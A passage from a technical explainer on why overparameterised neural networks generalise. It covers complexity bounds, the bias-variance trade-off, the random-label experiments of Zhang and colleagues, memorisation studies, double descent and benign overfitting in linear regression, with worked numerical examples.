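Here $e_i(h)$ is 1 if $h$ gets example $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and the expectation $E$ averages over samples and tosses. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, no classifier in the class has a gap larger than

$$2R_n(H) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If the class contains a single classifier, the plus and minus signs mostly cancel, and $R_n$ is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound on the gap is then about 1.5 percentage points. If the class can produce every labelling of the sample, some classifier errs on exactly the examples whose coin came up heads. These are about half of the sample, so $R_n$ is about 1/2 and the bound is about 1, which is vacuous again.

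The argument that many free parameters make generalisation hard depends on how well a network can fit random labels on ordinary images. Experiments in 2017 showed that large networks can fit them almost perfectly, although some researchers had hoped that natural data and gradient descent would prevent this.

### Bias and variance

The bounds so far limit the gap between training error and true error. A different argument, from statistics, concerns how the true error itself should change as a network grows. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) applied this argument to neural networks. It assumes numerical outputs and measures error by the squared difference between output and target, but it also covers classification with two classes if one codes them as numbers.

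Let $f_S(x)$ be the output at $x$ after training on the sample $S$, and let $g(x)$ be the average of the correct answers at $x$, which is the best possible prediction. Imagine repeating the training on many independent samples of the same size, and let $\bar f(x)$ be the average of the resulting outputs. The error of one network splits into two parts:

$$f_S(x) - g(x) = \big(f_S(x) - \bar f(x)\big) + \big(\bar f(x) - g(x)\big)$$

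Now square both sides and average over samples. The cross term is $2(\bar f(x) - g(x))$ times the average of $f_S(x) - \bar f(x)$, and that average is zero by the definition of $\bar f$. What remains is

$$E_S\big[(f_S(x) - g(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\bar f(x) - g(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias squared}} + \underbrace{E_S\big[(f_S(x) - \bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Bias in this sense is the error that would remain after averaging the learner's predictions over all possible training sets. Variance is how much the prediction depends on the training set. If the observed answers at $x$ are noisy, their spread around $g(x)$ adds a third term that no method can remove.

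Suppose that each of the eleven measurements in the example now has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The line and the polynomial are both unbiased, because both can represent the true straight line exactly. At $x = 0.5$, however, the line's prediction has a variance of about 0.3 and the polynomial's has a variance of about 95. If the true relationship were curved, the line would also have a bias that more measurements could not remove, and a polynomial of moderate degree might do best.

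Textbooks presented such cases as examples of a general trade-off between bias and variance. As a model grows, its bias falls because it can represent more functions, and its variance rises because it has more ways to follow the noise. Their sum, plotted against model size, is a U-shaped curve with the best model at the bottom. A network large enough to interpolate its training set would be far up the right-hand side, with high error.

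Geman and colleagues looked for this trade-off in real networks. In one task, they trained a network to classify points in a rectangle as above or below a wave, using 100 independent training sets of 100 points each. Bias fell and variance rose as they added hidden units, the units between input and output. With clean labels, 15 hidden units did best. When they displaced each point at random before choosing its label, a single hidden unit did best, because variance now contributed more to the error than bias did.

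Their experiments with handwritten digits gave less clear results. They used images of 16 by 16 black or white pixels, flipped each pixel with probability 0.2 to make the task harder, and trained each network on 200 images. The results again followed the expected trend, except that variance dipped among the largest networks. They suspected that their stopping rule had interfered, because for each size they had stopped training at whatever point gave the lowest error. In the layout they describe, the network with 24 hidden units had 6,418 parameters, and even a network with one hidden unit would have had 277, more than the number of training images. The experiment therefore already used overparameterised networks, and it only partly supported the right-hand side of the U.

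The bias-variance decomposition is an identity and holds for every learner. The U-shaped error curve is an additional claim about how bias and variance change with model size, and the derivation doesn't require variance to keep rising as parameters are added. In many later experiments, test error fell a second time once networks grew past the interpolation threshold. In 1992, Geman and colleagues concluded that the networks of the day were largely inadequate for hard problems in perception. They advised researchers to look for the right biases to build in, and expected less from better learning procedures.

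### Early advice on the size of a network

By then, theorists had already turned VC dimension into practical advice. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, considered networks of threshold units with $W$ weights and $N$ units. Suppose that the number of training examples is at least

$$\frac{32W}{\varepsilon} \ln \frac{32N}{\varepsilon}$$

and that training finds weights with an error of at most $\varepsilon/2$ on them. Then the true error is almost certainly at most $\varepsilon$. For 10,000 weights, 100 units and a true error of 10%, the formula asks for 33 million examples. Baum and Haussler thought the constant 32 was certainly too high and doubted that the logarithm was needed in practice. Without them, what is left is $W/\varepsilon$, or ten examples per weight for 90% accuracy. This matched a rule of thumb from the engineer Bernard Widrow, which they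 reported "appears to work fairly well in practice". By that rule the CIFAR-10 network would need 16 million images.

If each weight requires ten examples, a network with fewer weights needs fewer examples. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, from Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories, recommends as a design principle using as few free parameters as possible without reducing the network's computing power too much. The main method was weight sharing. A feature detector takes a small patch of the image as input, and the network applies the same detector, with the same weights, at every position. This reduces the number of parameters while keeping the number of connections large.

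LeCun had tried this in 1989 on 480 small images of digits, with 320 for training and 160 for testing. All five of his networks fitted the training set perfectly:

| Network | Connections | Free parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 2,570 | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| One fully connected hidden layer | 3,214 | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Two hidden layers looking at small patches | 1,226 | 1,226 | 88.5% |
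| The same, with shared weights in the first | 2,266 | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| Shared weights in both | 5,194 | 1,060 | 98.4% |

The number of parameters explains little of the improvement, although LeCun took the results as evidence for cutting parameters and the best network does have the fewest. The second network has more parameters than the first and does better. From the third to the fifth, the count falls by only 14% while the error falls from 11.5% to 1.6%. All five have at least three times as many parameters as training images. Weight sharing reduced the number of parameters, but it also built in the assumption that a stroke means the same thing wherever it appears. That assumption helped on this test because the 480 images were 120 drawings in four horizontal positions each, split at random, so most test images had a shifted copy in the training set.

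In the same period, Martin and Pittman trained networks on hand-printed digits from bank cheques and on hand-printed letters, and found that the number of connections had "surprisingly little effect on generalization". This result also counted against a simple rule, but it does not contradict the theory, which predicts poor generalisation when examples are scarce, because their training set was large.

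In 1996, Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, started from the observation that networks often did well with far fewer training examples than weights. He proposed that what mattered was how large the weights were. His result concerns networks of sigmoid units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve between two fixed values. The absolute values of the weights entering each unit may add up to at most $A$, but the number of units can be anything. A training example counts as correct only if the output has the right sign and is at least $\gamma$ away from zero, a distance known as the margin. For a network of $\ell$ layers with $d$ inputs, the true error exceeds the share of examples that fail this stricter test by an amount that shrinks roughly as

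$$(cA)^{\ell(\ell+1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}}$$

for a fixed margin, where $c$ is a constant. The number of weights does not appear.

A unit's usable capacity can depend on the total size of its weights rather than their number. Suppose a unit adds up the outputs of a million others, with weights whose absolute values total $A$. This sum is $A$ times a weighted average, and a random sample can estimate an average well however large the population is, as in an opinion poll. Drawing $k$ of the million units with probability proportional to the size of their weights reproduces the sum with an error of about $A/\sqrt{k}$. If an error smaller than $\gamma$ is harmless, about $A^2/\gamma^2$ units can replace the million, and the rest add no usable capacity.

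Bartlett offered this as a plausible explanation of why networks generalise, and as support for training methods that keep weights small. The numerical guarantee is weak because its first factor grows very quickly with depth. For $A = 10$ and $c = 1$, this factor is 1,000 with two layers and $10^{15}$ with five. Still, Bartlett showed that a guarantee can hold with an unlimited number of parameters, so the number of parameters cannot be the only thing that matters.

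### An upper limit for the worst case

All of these bounds are upper limits on the gap. A limit above 1 is still true, but it gives no reason to expect a large gap. The CIFAR-10 network with a bound of 19 could have a gap of half a percentage point without contradicting the theory.

Much of the bound's slack comes from covering every classifier in the class, including those that training would never return. Suppose we set all but 45 of the network's 1,649,402 parameters at random before seeing the data, and train only the 45. The resulting classifier still belongs to the full class, for which the bound is 19. But training could return only $2^{32 \times 45}$ classifiers, and counting just those gives the 10-point guarantee. The network is as large as before, and only the training procedure has changed. Ordinary gradient descent moves all the parameters, so this count does not apply to it,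 but it may still strongly favour some classifiers over others. The finite-class bound treats all $M$ classifiers alike, so it does not account for any such preference. Later bounds weight the classifiers by a prior chosen before training.

The theory contains negative results, but they are easy to over-interpret. Baum and Haussler proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, any learning algorithm that uses fewer than about $W/\varepsilon$ examples will sometimes end up with an error above $\varepsilon$, even though some setting of the weights makes no errors. A more general theorem, which Zhao describes as central to the classical theory, is that a class is learnable from a fixed number of examples, whatever their source, if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

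Both results are about the worst-case source of data. The proof of the general theorem uses a large set of points that the class can shatter and labels them arbitrarily. The learner sees the labels of some points and learns nothing about the others, as with the porridge bowls in the no-free-lunch theorem. So every algorithm fails on some source when it has too few examples. That source need not resemble photographs or handwritten digits, where similar inputs usually share a label. Proving that a large network must fail on photographs would require showing that its training procedure picks a bad classifier for them, and the classical argument makes no assumptions about the training procedure or the data.

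## Can real networks fit labels that contain nothing to learn?

Even if a network can represent a classifier that fits arbitrary labels on real photographs, gradient descent might never find it. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every training label with a random one and retrained standard image classifiers with the same settings. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "airplane" throughout training. The random labels have no connection with the images, so learning them can't help a network classify new photographs. The researchers expected training to stall or slow down badly.

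It did neither. On CIFAR-10, a small version of Google's Inception network reached 100% training accuracy on random labels, just as it did on the true ones. (This is the network for which the finite-class bound came out at 19.) The other networks were a small AlexNet, which is an older convolutional design, and two plain networks with fully connected layers. The table gives accuracies in percent, all without regularisation:

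| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Inception classifies about 89% of test images correctly with the usual regularisation and 85.75% without it. The random-label runs in the table used no regularisation, so the lower figure is the fair comparison. Inception's gap between training and test accuracy is therefore 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones, although the architecture, images and training settings are the same. Architecture also affects generalisation. The network with three hidden layers has slightly more parameters than Inception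 and also fits the training set perfectly, but it misclassifies 48% of test images, compared with 14% for Inception.

ImageNet is a harder case, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. A full-sized Inception network still fitted 95.2% of the random labels, without any settings tuned for the purpose. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

### Partly wrong labels and scrambled images

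Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, giving each image a random class with probability $p$. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption. Test error rose steadily with $p$, reaching 90%, the error rate of random guessing, when all the labels were random. So a network can fit the wrong labels and still learn from the correct ones.

In other runs they kept the labels and altered the images. One version applied the same shuffle of the pixels to every image, another shuffled each image differently, and a third replaced the pixels with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the real ones. The networks fitted all of these as well. They began fitting the random pixels sooner than they began fitting real photographs with random labels. The researchers suggest that noise images differ more from one another than photographs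 of the same class do, which makes it easier to give each its own label.

Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones, but only by a small constant factor. Gradient descent therefore easily reaches zero training error even when the labels contain nothing to learn, so whatever makes training easy cannot explain why networks generalise.

### Switching regularisation off

Classical theory also allows a small gap when the class of classifiers is huge, provided regularisation confines the search to a small part of it. Zhang and colleagues examined three common regularisation methods: weight decay, which penalises large weights; dropout, which sets randomly chosen features to zero during training; and data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, such as random crops.

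On CIFAR-10 these methods made little difference. Inception's test accuracy was 89.05% with random crops and weight decay, and 85.75% with neither. On ImageNet they made far more:

| Regularisation on ImageNet, true labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Augmentation, dropout and weight decay | 77.84% |
| Augmentation only | 72.95% |
| Weight decay only | 67.18% |
| None | 59.80% |

Regularisation did not reliably stop networks from fitting random labels either. With weight decay, Inception still fitted all the random CIFAR-10 labels and the two fully connected networks fitted at least 99% of them, but AlexNet failed to converge. Inception also fitted more than 99% of random labels when each pass used freshly cropped, flipped or rotated images, though this took more passes and a changed training schedule. On ImageNet, it fitted 91% of random labels with both dropout and weight decay.

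The paper concludes that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the gap between training and test accuracy. The claim that it isn't sufficient is well supported, but whether it is necessary depends on what counts as generalising. Without regularisation, the ImageNet network reached 59.8% test accuracy, where chance is 0.1%, so networks can learn a great deal without it. But that network also got 99.5% of its training images right, which leaves a large gap of about 40 points, and adding regularisation nearly halved its test error.

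### Why so few parameters are enough

The experiments show that particular networks fit particular random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a very simple network can fit *any* labels on *any* $n$ distinct inputs. It has one hidden layer of $n$ ReLU units:

$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(a \cdot x - b_j,\, 0)$$

An input $x$ consists of $d$ numbers. All $n$ units share one list of $d$ weights, $a$, which turns the input into a single number, its projection $a \cdot x$. Each unit also has its own threshold $b_j$ and output weight $w_j$, so the network has $2n + d$ parameters.

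The proof builds the network in three steps. The first is to choose $a$ so that all $n$ training inputs have different projections, which almost any choice achieves. The second is to sort the inputs by projection and put one threshold just below each, so that thresholds and projections alternate. A unit outputs zero for every input below its threshold, so the first input activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on. The third step is to set the output weights one at a time. Each new weight corrects the output for its own input without changing the outputs for earlier inputs.

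Take three inputs with projections 1, 2 and 3, thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and labels +1, −1 and +1. The weights must satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}
0.5\,w_1 &= 1 \\
1.5\,w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 &= -1 \\
2.5\,w_1 + 1.5\,w_2 + 0.5\,w_3 &= 1
\end{aligned}$$

The first line gives $w_1 = 2$. The second becomes $3 + 0.5\,w_2 = -1$, so $w_2 = -8$. The third becomes $5 - 12 + 0.5\,w_3 = 1$, so $w_3 = 16$.

The same recipe works for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Labels can be any numbers, so the ten classes can be numbered 0 to 9, and the network needs 2 × 50,000 + 3,072 = 103,072 parameters, about a sixteenth as many as Inception. The recipe can fit any labels on *every* set of $n$ distinct points, whereas a high VC dimension guarantees this only for at least one set of a given size.

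A perfect fit does not determine the predictions for new inputs. In the example, an input with projection 2.8 gets the output −1, although the nearest training input has the label +1. Moving the third threshold from 2.5 to 2.1 and recomputing $w_3$ (now about 8.9) keeps the fit perfect but changes the output at 2.8 to about +0.4.

### Which explanations fail

If a theory's upper limit on the gap does not depend on the training labels, the limit must be the same for true and random labels. Inception's gap on random labels is 90 points, so a valid limit must be at least 90 points and cannot explain the gap of 14 points on true labels.

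VC dimension fails in this way because it depends only on the architecture. The near-perfect fits to random labels suggest that Rademacher complexity is near its maximum, where the bound is vacuous.

Uniform stability is a property of the training procedure rather than of the class. It is the most that replacing one training example can change the loss on any input, whatever the training set. If this number is small, so is the gap. Hardt, Recht and Singer had used the idea in 2015 to put an upper limit on the gap of networks trained with few, small steps of stochastic gradient descent. Hardt and Recht also co-wrote the random-label paper, as the retrospective essay *the paper that killed deep learning theory* notes. But the definition covers every training set, including those with random labels, where the gap is 90 points, so the number cannot be small for networks trained as long as these.

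*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) turns the argument into a test for any proposed measure of generalisation. The test computes the measure once after training on true labels and again after training on random ones. If the two values are the same, the measure cannot explain why networks generalise.

Gradient descent may reach only part of what the architecture can represent, but even that part is too large for the classical theory to explain generalisation. Zhang and colleagues call the size of this reachable part the effective capacity, and Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why it cannot be small. If it were, the gap between training error and true error would be small even for random labels. The true error on random labels is bound to be high, so the training error would also have to be high, but it was almost zero.

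This does not rule out explanations that take the data into account. Training on true labels may reach only classifiers that are simple in some sense, even though training on random labels reaches ones that are not. Researchers later tried to use this by deriving bounds that depend on properties of the trained network. A follow-up essay, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, describes these attempts.

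### Patterns first, noise later

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) investigated whether networks that can memorise random labels learn true ones in the same way. They trained a network for one pass through its data from each of 100 random starts, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it classified many examples correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time. When random noise replaced the images, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would produce. Memorising examples one by one should make them all about equally hard, so the easy examples in the real data are evidence that the network was using patterns they shared.

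The tendency to learn patterns before noise was clearest when Arpit and colleagues replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of the wrong labels, then fell as it fitted them. They also measured how complex the classifier was, using the share of validation images whose predicted class they could change by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. That share rose sharply as the network went from learning patterns to fitting noise.

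Some arithmetic suggests why networks might learn patterns before they fit wrong labels. If 40% of CIFAR-10 labels are replaced by random classes, a photograph of a cat still has the label "cat" with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, and each of the nine wrong labels with probability 0.04. Thousands of correctly labelled cat photographs push the weights in a similar direction, while the wrong labels push them in nine different directions and partly cancel out. To fit a wrong label, the network has to use features that distinguish that photograph from the others. This is only a sketch, and Arpit and colleagues say it is unclear why networks reach solutions that generalise when they can also fit noise.

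Their results also qualify the earlier finding about regularisation. With well-chosen settings, dropout greatly reduced the share of random labels that a network had fitted by the end of training, but hardly lowered the best validation accuracy on real data. So a regulariser can limit memorisation much more than it limits learning, although it usually did not with the default settings used in the 2016 experiments.

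*Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) later compared the outcomes of learning and memorising, and concluded that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize". That fits the three-point example, where many settings reproduce the same labels and the data give no reason to prefer one.

A network trained on random labels can still learn something from the images, which are not random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then continued training them on fresh images with either real or new random labels. The first stage sometimes helped the second, because the network had learned properties of the images. Under other conditions it hindered the second stage, because the later layers had become too specialised to the first set of labels.

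### Did generalisation need rethinking?

In 2016 Zhang and colleagues argued that nobody had yet found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that such measures had existed for decades and that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. Wilson argues that the behaviour is not special to neural networks and that older theory already accounts for it.

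For the first part, Wilson fits a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of $x$. The penalty favours low powers where they are enough, so the polynomial follows structured data reasonably well, but it can also pass exactly through pure noise. Wilson then uses a Gaussian process to repeat the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that starts from a probability distribution over functions, typically one in which similar inputs tend to get similar outputs. It fits every training label, right or wrong, and its performance on new images declines steadily as the share of wrong labels grows, as the networks' did.

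This part of the reply is right, and the 2016 paper already contained evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues had trained a closely related kernel method, which also predicts from the similarity between images, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The method matched every training label, and its test error was only 1.2% without regularisation.

For the second part, Wilson points to PAC-Bayes bounds and their relatives, which depend on how probable a classifier was under a weighting chosen before training, or on how far a computer can compress it. These bounds pass the 2021 test. Because random labels are almost always incompressible, a network that reproduces 50,000 of them from ten classes almost certainly takes at least about 166,000 bits to describe. If we use this many bits in the finite-class bound, in place of 32 for each parameter, the limit on the gap is

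$$\sqrt{\frac{166{,}000 \times \ln 2}{2 \times 50{,}000}} \approx 1.07$$

which is vacuous, as it should be. For true labels, Wilson cites a bound that puts the error of a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters at no more than 16.6%.

So the random-label experiment rules out explanations that ignore the labels, but not learning theory as a whole. Wilson reasonably complains that the 2021 article gives PAC-Bayes bounds a single sentence. But the article also drops the claim that no formal measure had been found, so Wilson overstates the case in saying that its position is unchanged. Although the theory is old, the calculations for neural networks that Wilson cites date from 2017 or later. In 2016 the theory established that a compressible network must generalise, but not that real networks trained on photographs were compressible enough.

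Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these bounds still leave the main question open. Such a bound is tight only if the classifiers that fit the data are also compressible under the chosen weighting, and whether they are depends on the data. The bound can certify that a particular trained network has a small gap without assuming that the world is simple, but it does not explain why training on photographs leads to a compressible network. Wilson agrees that this is not fully understood, and calls it an open question why larger networks seem to favour compressible solutions more strongly.

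Reproducing the pattern with another method also does not explain how well networks perform. When Zhang and colleagues fitted their kernel method exactly to the true CIFAR-10 labels, its test error was 46%, against 14% for the unregularised Inception network. According to Wilson, networks are distinctive because they learn which inputs to treat as similar, whereas a standard kernel method fixes this in advance. That can't fully explain the gap here, because the kernel method's error fell to 17% when Zhang and colleagues first passed the images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random filters. Most of the advantage on this task therefore came from the convolutional structure, before any training of the filters.

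## Why can test error fall again as a network grows?

The networks that fitted random CIFAR-10 labels all had between one and two million parameters, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of size. The bias-variance argument predicts that test error falls and then rises as a network grows. Researchers who trained networks of many sizes found this U-shaped curve, but they also found that test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which training error first reaches zero, and falls again in larger networks. They call this pattern double descent.

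### What the experiments found

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named the pattern in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. Their cleanest example is a network with one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values. Training adjusts only the output weights, by least squares, so there is no doubt that it finds the best fit. With 10,000 MNIST digits as training data, the threshold comes at 10,000 hidden features, where the network could not classify new digits at all. With more features, its test error fell below the lowest point of the U. An infinitely wide version, which is a kernel method, did better than any finite one.

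They then trained all the weights of ordinary one-hidden-layer networks on 4,000 digits. Each network had ten outputs, so it had 40,000 target values to match, and the threshold was at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. Small networks often get stuck in poor solutions, so the researchers started each one from the weights of a smaller trained network. Without this step, the results varied more, but the peak was still visible.

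In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the same pattern in modern architectures. They varied the width of a five-layer convolutional network and of ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, and the size of transformers that translate between languages. In some runs they added label noise by giving each training image a randomly chosen wrong label with a fixed probability. They trained the ResNets for 4,000 passes through the data.

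| Data | Network | Label noise | Peak as size grows? | Peak as training continues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 10% or 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | None | No, a plateau | No |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 10% to 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 10% or 20% | Yes | Yes |
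| Translation | Transformer | None | Yes | No |

The convolutional rows are for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. On clean CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, the same network did show a peak when trained with Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each parameter. So label noise makes the peak larger but isn't essential to it. Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that the peak requires a mismatch between the data and what the network can easily represent, and that wrong labels are one way to create it.

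The last column concerns a single network over the course of training. With noisy labels, a large network's test error falls, rises as training error approaches zero, and falls again if training continues. For a medium-sized network that can barely fit its training set, test error doesn't fall a second time, and is lowest if training stops early.

More training data can also raise test error. Transformers of some sizes translated worse after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000. A larger training set is harder to fit, so it moves the peak in test error towards larger networks. A network that was past the peak can then be at it. Data augmentation and label noise move the peak in the same direction.

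Nakkiran and colleagues bring these cases together with a quantity they call effective model complexity. For a training procedure $T$ and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, it is the largest training set that the procedure can fit almost perfectly:

$$\mathrm{EMC}(T) = \max\{\,n : E_S[L_S(T(S))] \leq \varepsilon\,\}$$

They hypothesise that making a training procedure more powerful reduces test error except when this number is close to the actual number of examples. Unlike VC dimension, this number depends on the labels and on how long training lasts, so the hypothesis can account for peaks in test error over training time. But they chose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ by rule of thumb and have no definition of "close", which makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

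A more recent comparison, *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), reports that test accuracy on MNIST rose from 95.4% at the threshold to 96.9% in a network with 93 times as many parameters as needed to reach it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from about 27.6% near the threshold to 72.0%. These figures support the second fall in test error but don't establish a peak, which would require smaller networks to have done better than those at the threshold.

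### Thirty years of earlier sightings

Others saw such a curve before Belkin and colleagues, as Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*. In 1989 Vallet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on artificial data and found that error peaked when the number of examples matched the number of features. Opper and colleagues proved in 1990 that, in certain settings, error falls as one moves away from that point. In 2000 Duin published curves for real data that look much like the later ones, and Skurichina and Duin improved a classifier at the peak by adding random, useless features. Some methods showed no peak, including the support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin. Loog and colleagues acknowledge that Belkin and colleagues' 2018 results go well beyond this earlier work because they cover neural networks and random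 forests.

### The peak in linear regression

All the early sightings involved a method simple enough for exact calculation. Suppose each example has $p$ features, independent of one another, with mean zero and variance one. The target is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance $s$, and the squared true weights add up to $r$, the signal strength. A learner sees $n$ examples and picks the weights with the smallest squared error on them. If $p$ is larger than $n$, infinitely many choices fit perfectly, and the learner takes the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. (Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the same solution.)

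The excess error is the expected squared difference between the learner's prediction and the noise-free target on a new input. Write $g = p/n$. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, prove that, as $n$ and $p$ grow in a fixed ratio, the excess error approaches

$$\begin{cases} s\,\dfrac{g}{1-g} & \text{if } g < 1 \\[2ex] r\left(1 - \dfrac{1}{g}\right) + \dfrac{s}{g-1} & \text{if } g > 1 \end{cases}$$

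Below the threshold, all of the error is variance. Above it, the first term is bias squared, which arises because $n$ examples cover only $n$ of the $p$ dimensions, so the learner captures only a share $n/p$ of the signal. The second term is variance, which shrinks as features are added.

The table gives the excess error for $n = 100$, $s = 1$ and $r = 5$. The last column is for a different kind of data, discussed below.

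| Features | $g$ | Independent features | Features sharing one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| 110 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 200 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.6 | 0.13 |

When the number of weights $p$ equals the number of examples $n$, exactly one set of weights fits the data, including the noise. With 100 examples in 100 dimensions, there is nearly always some direction in which the examples hardly vary. If they vary by 0.01 in that direction, fitting noise of size 1 takes a weight of 100. A new input typically varies by 1 in the same direction, so this weight adds an error of 100 to its prediction. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) describes the same mechanism in terms of the data matrix, whose smallest singular values approach zero at $p = n$.

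With more features, the learner can spread the fit over many small weights. The sum of the squared weights falls from 14.5 at 110 features to 3.5 at 200 and 0.6 at 1,000. As Zhao stresses, none of this contradicts the bias-variance decomposition.

Here, however, the second descent only lowers the error to about 3.5, at 181 features, whereas the model with 50 features has an error of 1.0. By 1,000 features the weights are so small that the learner does little better than one that always predicts zero, whose error is 5. The column has no first descent because even the smallest model contains every feature that matters.

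The same formula explains how adding data can increase error, which *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines. With $p$ fixed at 100, the excess error is 3.5 with 50 examples, 9.5 with 90, and 1.0 with 200.

### When the second descent wins

Real features are rarely independent. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values because they show parts of the same object. In a simple model of such correlation, each example has one hidden factor $z$ with variance 1, the target is $\sqrt{5}\,z$ plus noise of variance 1, and every feature is $z$ plus its own independent noise, also of variance 1. The signal strength is still 5. Applying the general formula of Hastie and colleagues to this case gives the last column of the table.

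With one feature the excess error is about 2.5, because a single reading gives little information about $z$. The error falls to 0.54 at 17 features, climbs to a peak as high as before, and is back below 0.54 by about 300 features. At 1,000 features it is 0.13, a quarter of the lowest error before the peak. Extra features keep helping because the signal lies along the one direction in which the features vary most, and the learner can fit the noise along the other 999 directions.

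Hastie and colleagues also consider the case where small models leave out features that matter. Adding features then reduces the bias on both sides of the threshold, and if the small models missed enough of the signal, the lowest test error can occur above the threshold. Both cases are plausible for photographs. Applying these regression results to networks is still a large step, because Hastie and colleagues note that the correspondence holds only when training barely changes the weights, whereas most networks learn their features during training.

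### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

With 1,000 features, the learner in the shared-factor example fits every noisy training target exactly and still predicts well. Such overfitting is called *benign* if the learner's excess error goes to zero as the amount of data grows. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when this happens for the smallest-weight solution.

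List the directions in which the inputs vary, from the largest variance $\lambda_1$ downwards. Leave out the first $k$ directions, and let $v_k$ be the sum of the remaining variances and $q_k$ the sum of their squares. The two effective ranks are

$$\rho_k = \frac{v_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{v_k^2}{q_k}$$

Each is a way of counting the remaining directions. If there are $m$ of them with equal variance, both ranks equal $m$, and if one direction dominates, both are close to 1. Now let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $\rho_k$ is at least a constant times $n$. Provided $k^*$ is well below $n$, fitting the noise adds an excess error of

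$$s\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

up to constant factors. The first term is the ordinary cost of estimating weights for $k^*$ strong directions. The second is the cost of storing the noise in the weak ones.

Suppose a learner has 100 examples whose inputs vary along 10 strong directions of variance 1 and 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.001. The weak part of each example has a squared length of about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, and the weak parts of different examples are nearly at right angles. The learner can therefore fit noise of size 1 in one example by adding a tenth of that example's weak part to its weights, which hardly changes its predictions on the other examples. On a new input, this addition changes the prediction by about 0.01. The 100 examples together add about $100 \times 0.01^2 = 0.01$ to the squared error, which matches $n/R_{k^*} = 100/10{,}000$. The strong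 directions add more, about 10/100 = 0.1.

The total variance must also be small compared with $n$ times the largest variance, or the learner will lose the signal among the weak directions along with the noise. Independent features of equal variance do not meet this condition. At 1,000 features, their excess error is 4.6, of which noise contributes only 0.11 and lost signal the other 4.5.

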